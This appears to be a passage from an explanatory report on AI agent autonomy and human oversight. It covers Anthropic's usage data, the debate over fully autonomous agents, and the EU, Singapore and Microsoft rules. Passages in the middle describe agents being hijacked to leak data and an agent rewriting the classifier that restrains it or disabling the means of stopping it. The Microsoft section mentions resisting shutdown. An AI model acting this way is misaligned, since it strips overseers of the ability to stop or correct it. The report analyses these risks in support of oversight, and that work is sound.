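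Claude produced all these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect most of the underlying data for privacy reasons. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but rarely missed it. Other errors could bias the results in either direction. Customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, and many of the riskiest actions seem to have come from security tests rather than real use. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results before relying on them. A pharmacist checking a substitute drug has no such test, so programmers' habits may be a poor guide to other fields.

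### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Anthropic has further evidence for its view that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Among its employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

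Anthropic warns that the last two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures how long a task takes a person and the other how long the model runs. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time may be very useful for writing code that someone will test, but not for ordering insulin.

Too little autonomy still has a cost. If the pharmacy's agent asked about each of 2,080 orders a year, the questions would cost $10,400. If it acted alone and all the orders were for cheap products, each with a 0.5% chance of a $100 mistake, the mistakes would cost about $1,040.

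Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow with every increase in autonomy. They reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports, and considered how more autonomy affects values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. An inaccurate model that only chooses a tool may choose the wrong one, but its errors can compound if it carries out many steps. An outsider might also hijack an agent and make it leak confidential information, which could harm the user's finances or reputation. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can save time and help people do more, for example by guiding a blind person on a busy staircase. But people may spend some of that time finding and fixing the agent's errors, and some may lose their jobs.

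Their argument identifies ways autonomy could do harm, but it does not measure how often those harms occur. The claim that giving up control always adds risk is also too broad, because giving up control adds risk only to the extent that the control was working. Replacing a person's approval with a classifier's gives an agent more autonomy, but in Anthropic's trial it would have let far fewer dangerous commands through.

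But Mitchell and colleagues oppose something narrower than level 5. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". By this definition, an agent that reorders saline for months without human involvement is not fully autonomous if it can use only the ordering functions its developers gave it. The definition does cover an agent that could rewrite the classifier meant to restrain it, even if that agent usually consulted its user.

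With that definition, both sides could be right, because most agents could have more autonomy than they do now without being able to remove their own limits. The case against letting an agent remove its limits is strong, because no track record could show that doing so is safe. Each new tool the agent built for itself would make its conditions less like those in which it earned the record, and its first serious error might disable the means of stopping it. The drawbacks of forbidding agents to remove their limits seem small by comparison, since an agent can still write and run code within limits it cannot change.

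### Laws and published rules

The most important binding rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

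These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties would not cover every agent. An agent that orders saline is probably not high-risk, but one that selects drugs for patients might count as a medical device.

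The Act takes some account of uncertainty. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a likelier error calls for more oversight. Article 14 also requires that people be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. But the person has to notice that something is unfamiliar, because the article does not require the system to signal when it is unsure or to ask before acting.

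Singapore's framework is specifically for agents, and the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, organizations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 update that added case studies and advice on automation bias.

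Uncertainty does not appear in any of the framework's four headings, but limiting risks in advance can still protect against harm in unfamiliar situations. For example, a cap on spending works whether or not the agent recognizes that the situation is new.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes absolute bans that no user can override, including on assisting cyberattacks and resisting shutdown. Models must stay within the bounds that operators set, and any agent they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

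These provisions depend on the kind of harm and on who has authority, rather than on how well the model understands its situation. That makes sense for cyberattacks, because a model that is certain it should help with one is no safer than a model that has doubts. But the bans would not help the pharmacy's agent in a drug shortage, where every option is permitted and the danger is choosing the wrong one.

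| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it take account of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those responsible for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, through the probability of harm and the duty to make unexpected performance detectable |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, though organizations remain liable under other laws | Indirectly, through limits set in advance |
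| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own models, from 2027 | Not in its bans, which depend on harm and authority |

Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its trial of permission prompts supports the advice. None of these three rules requires such approval. A regulator that wanted to address uncertainty directly could borrow from the rules for cars and require each organization to state the conditions in which its agent's performance has been tested and what the agent will do outside them.
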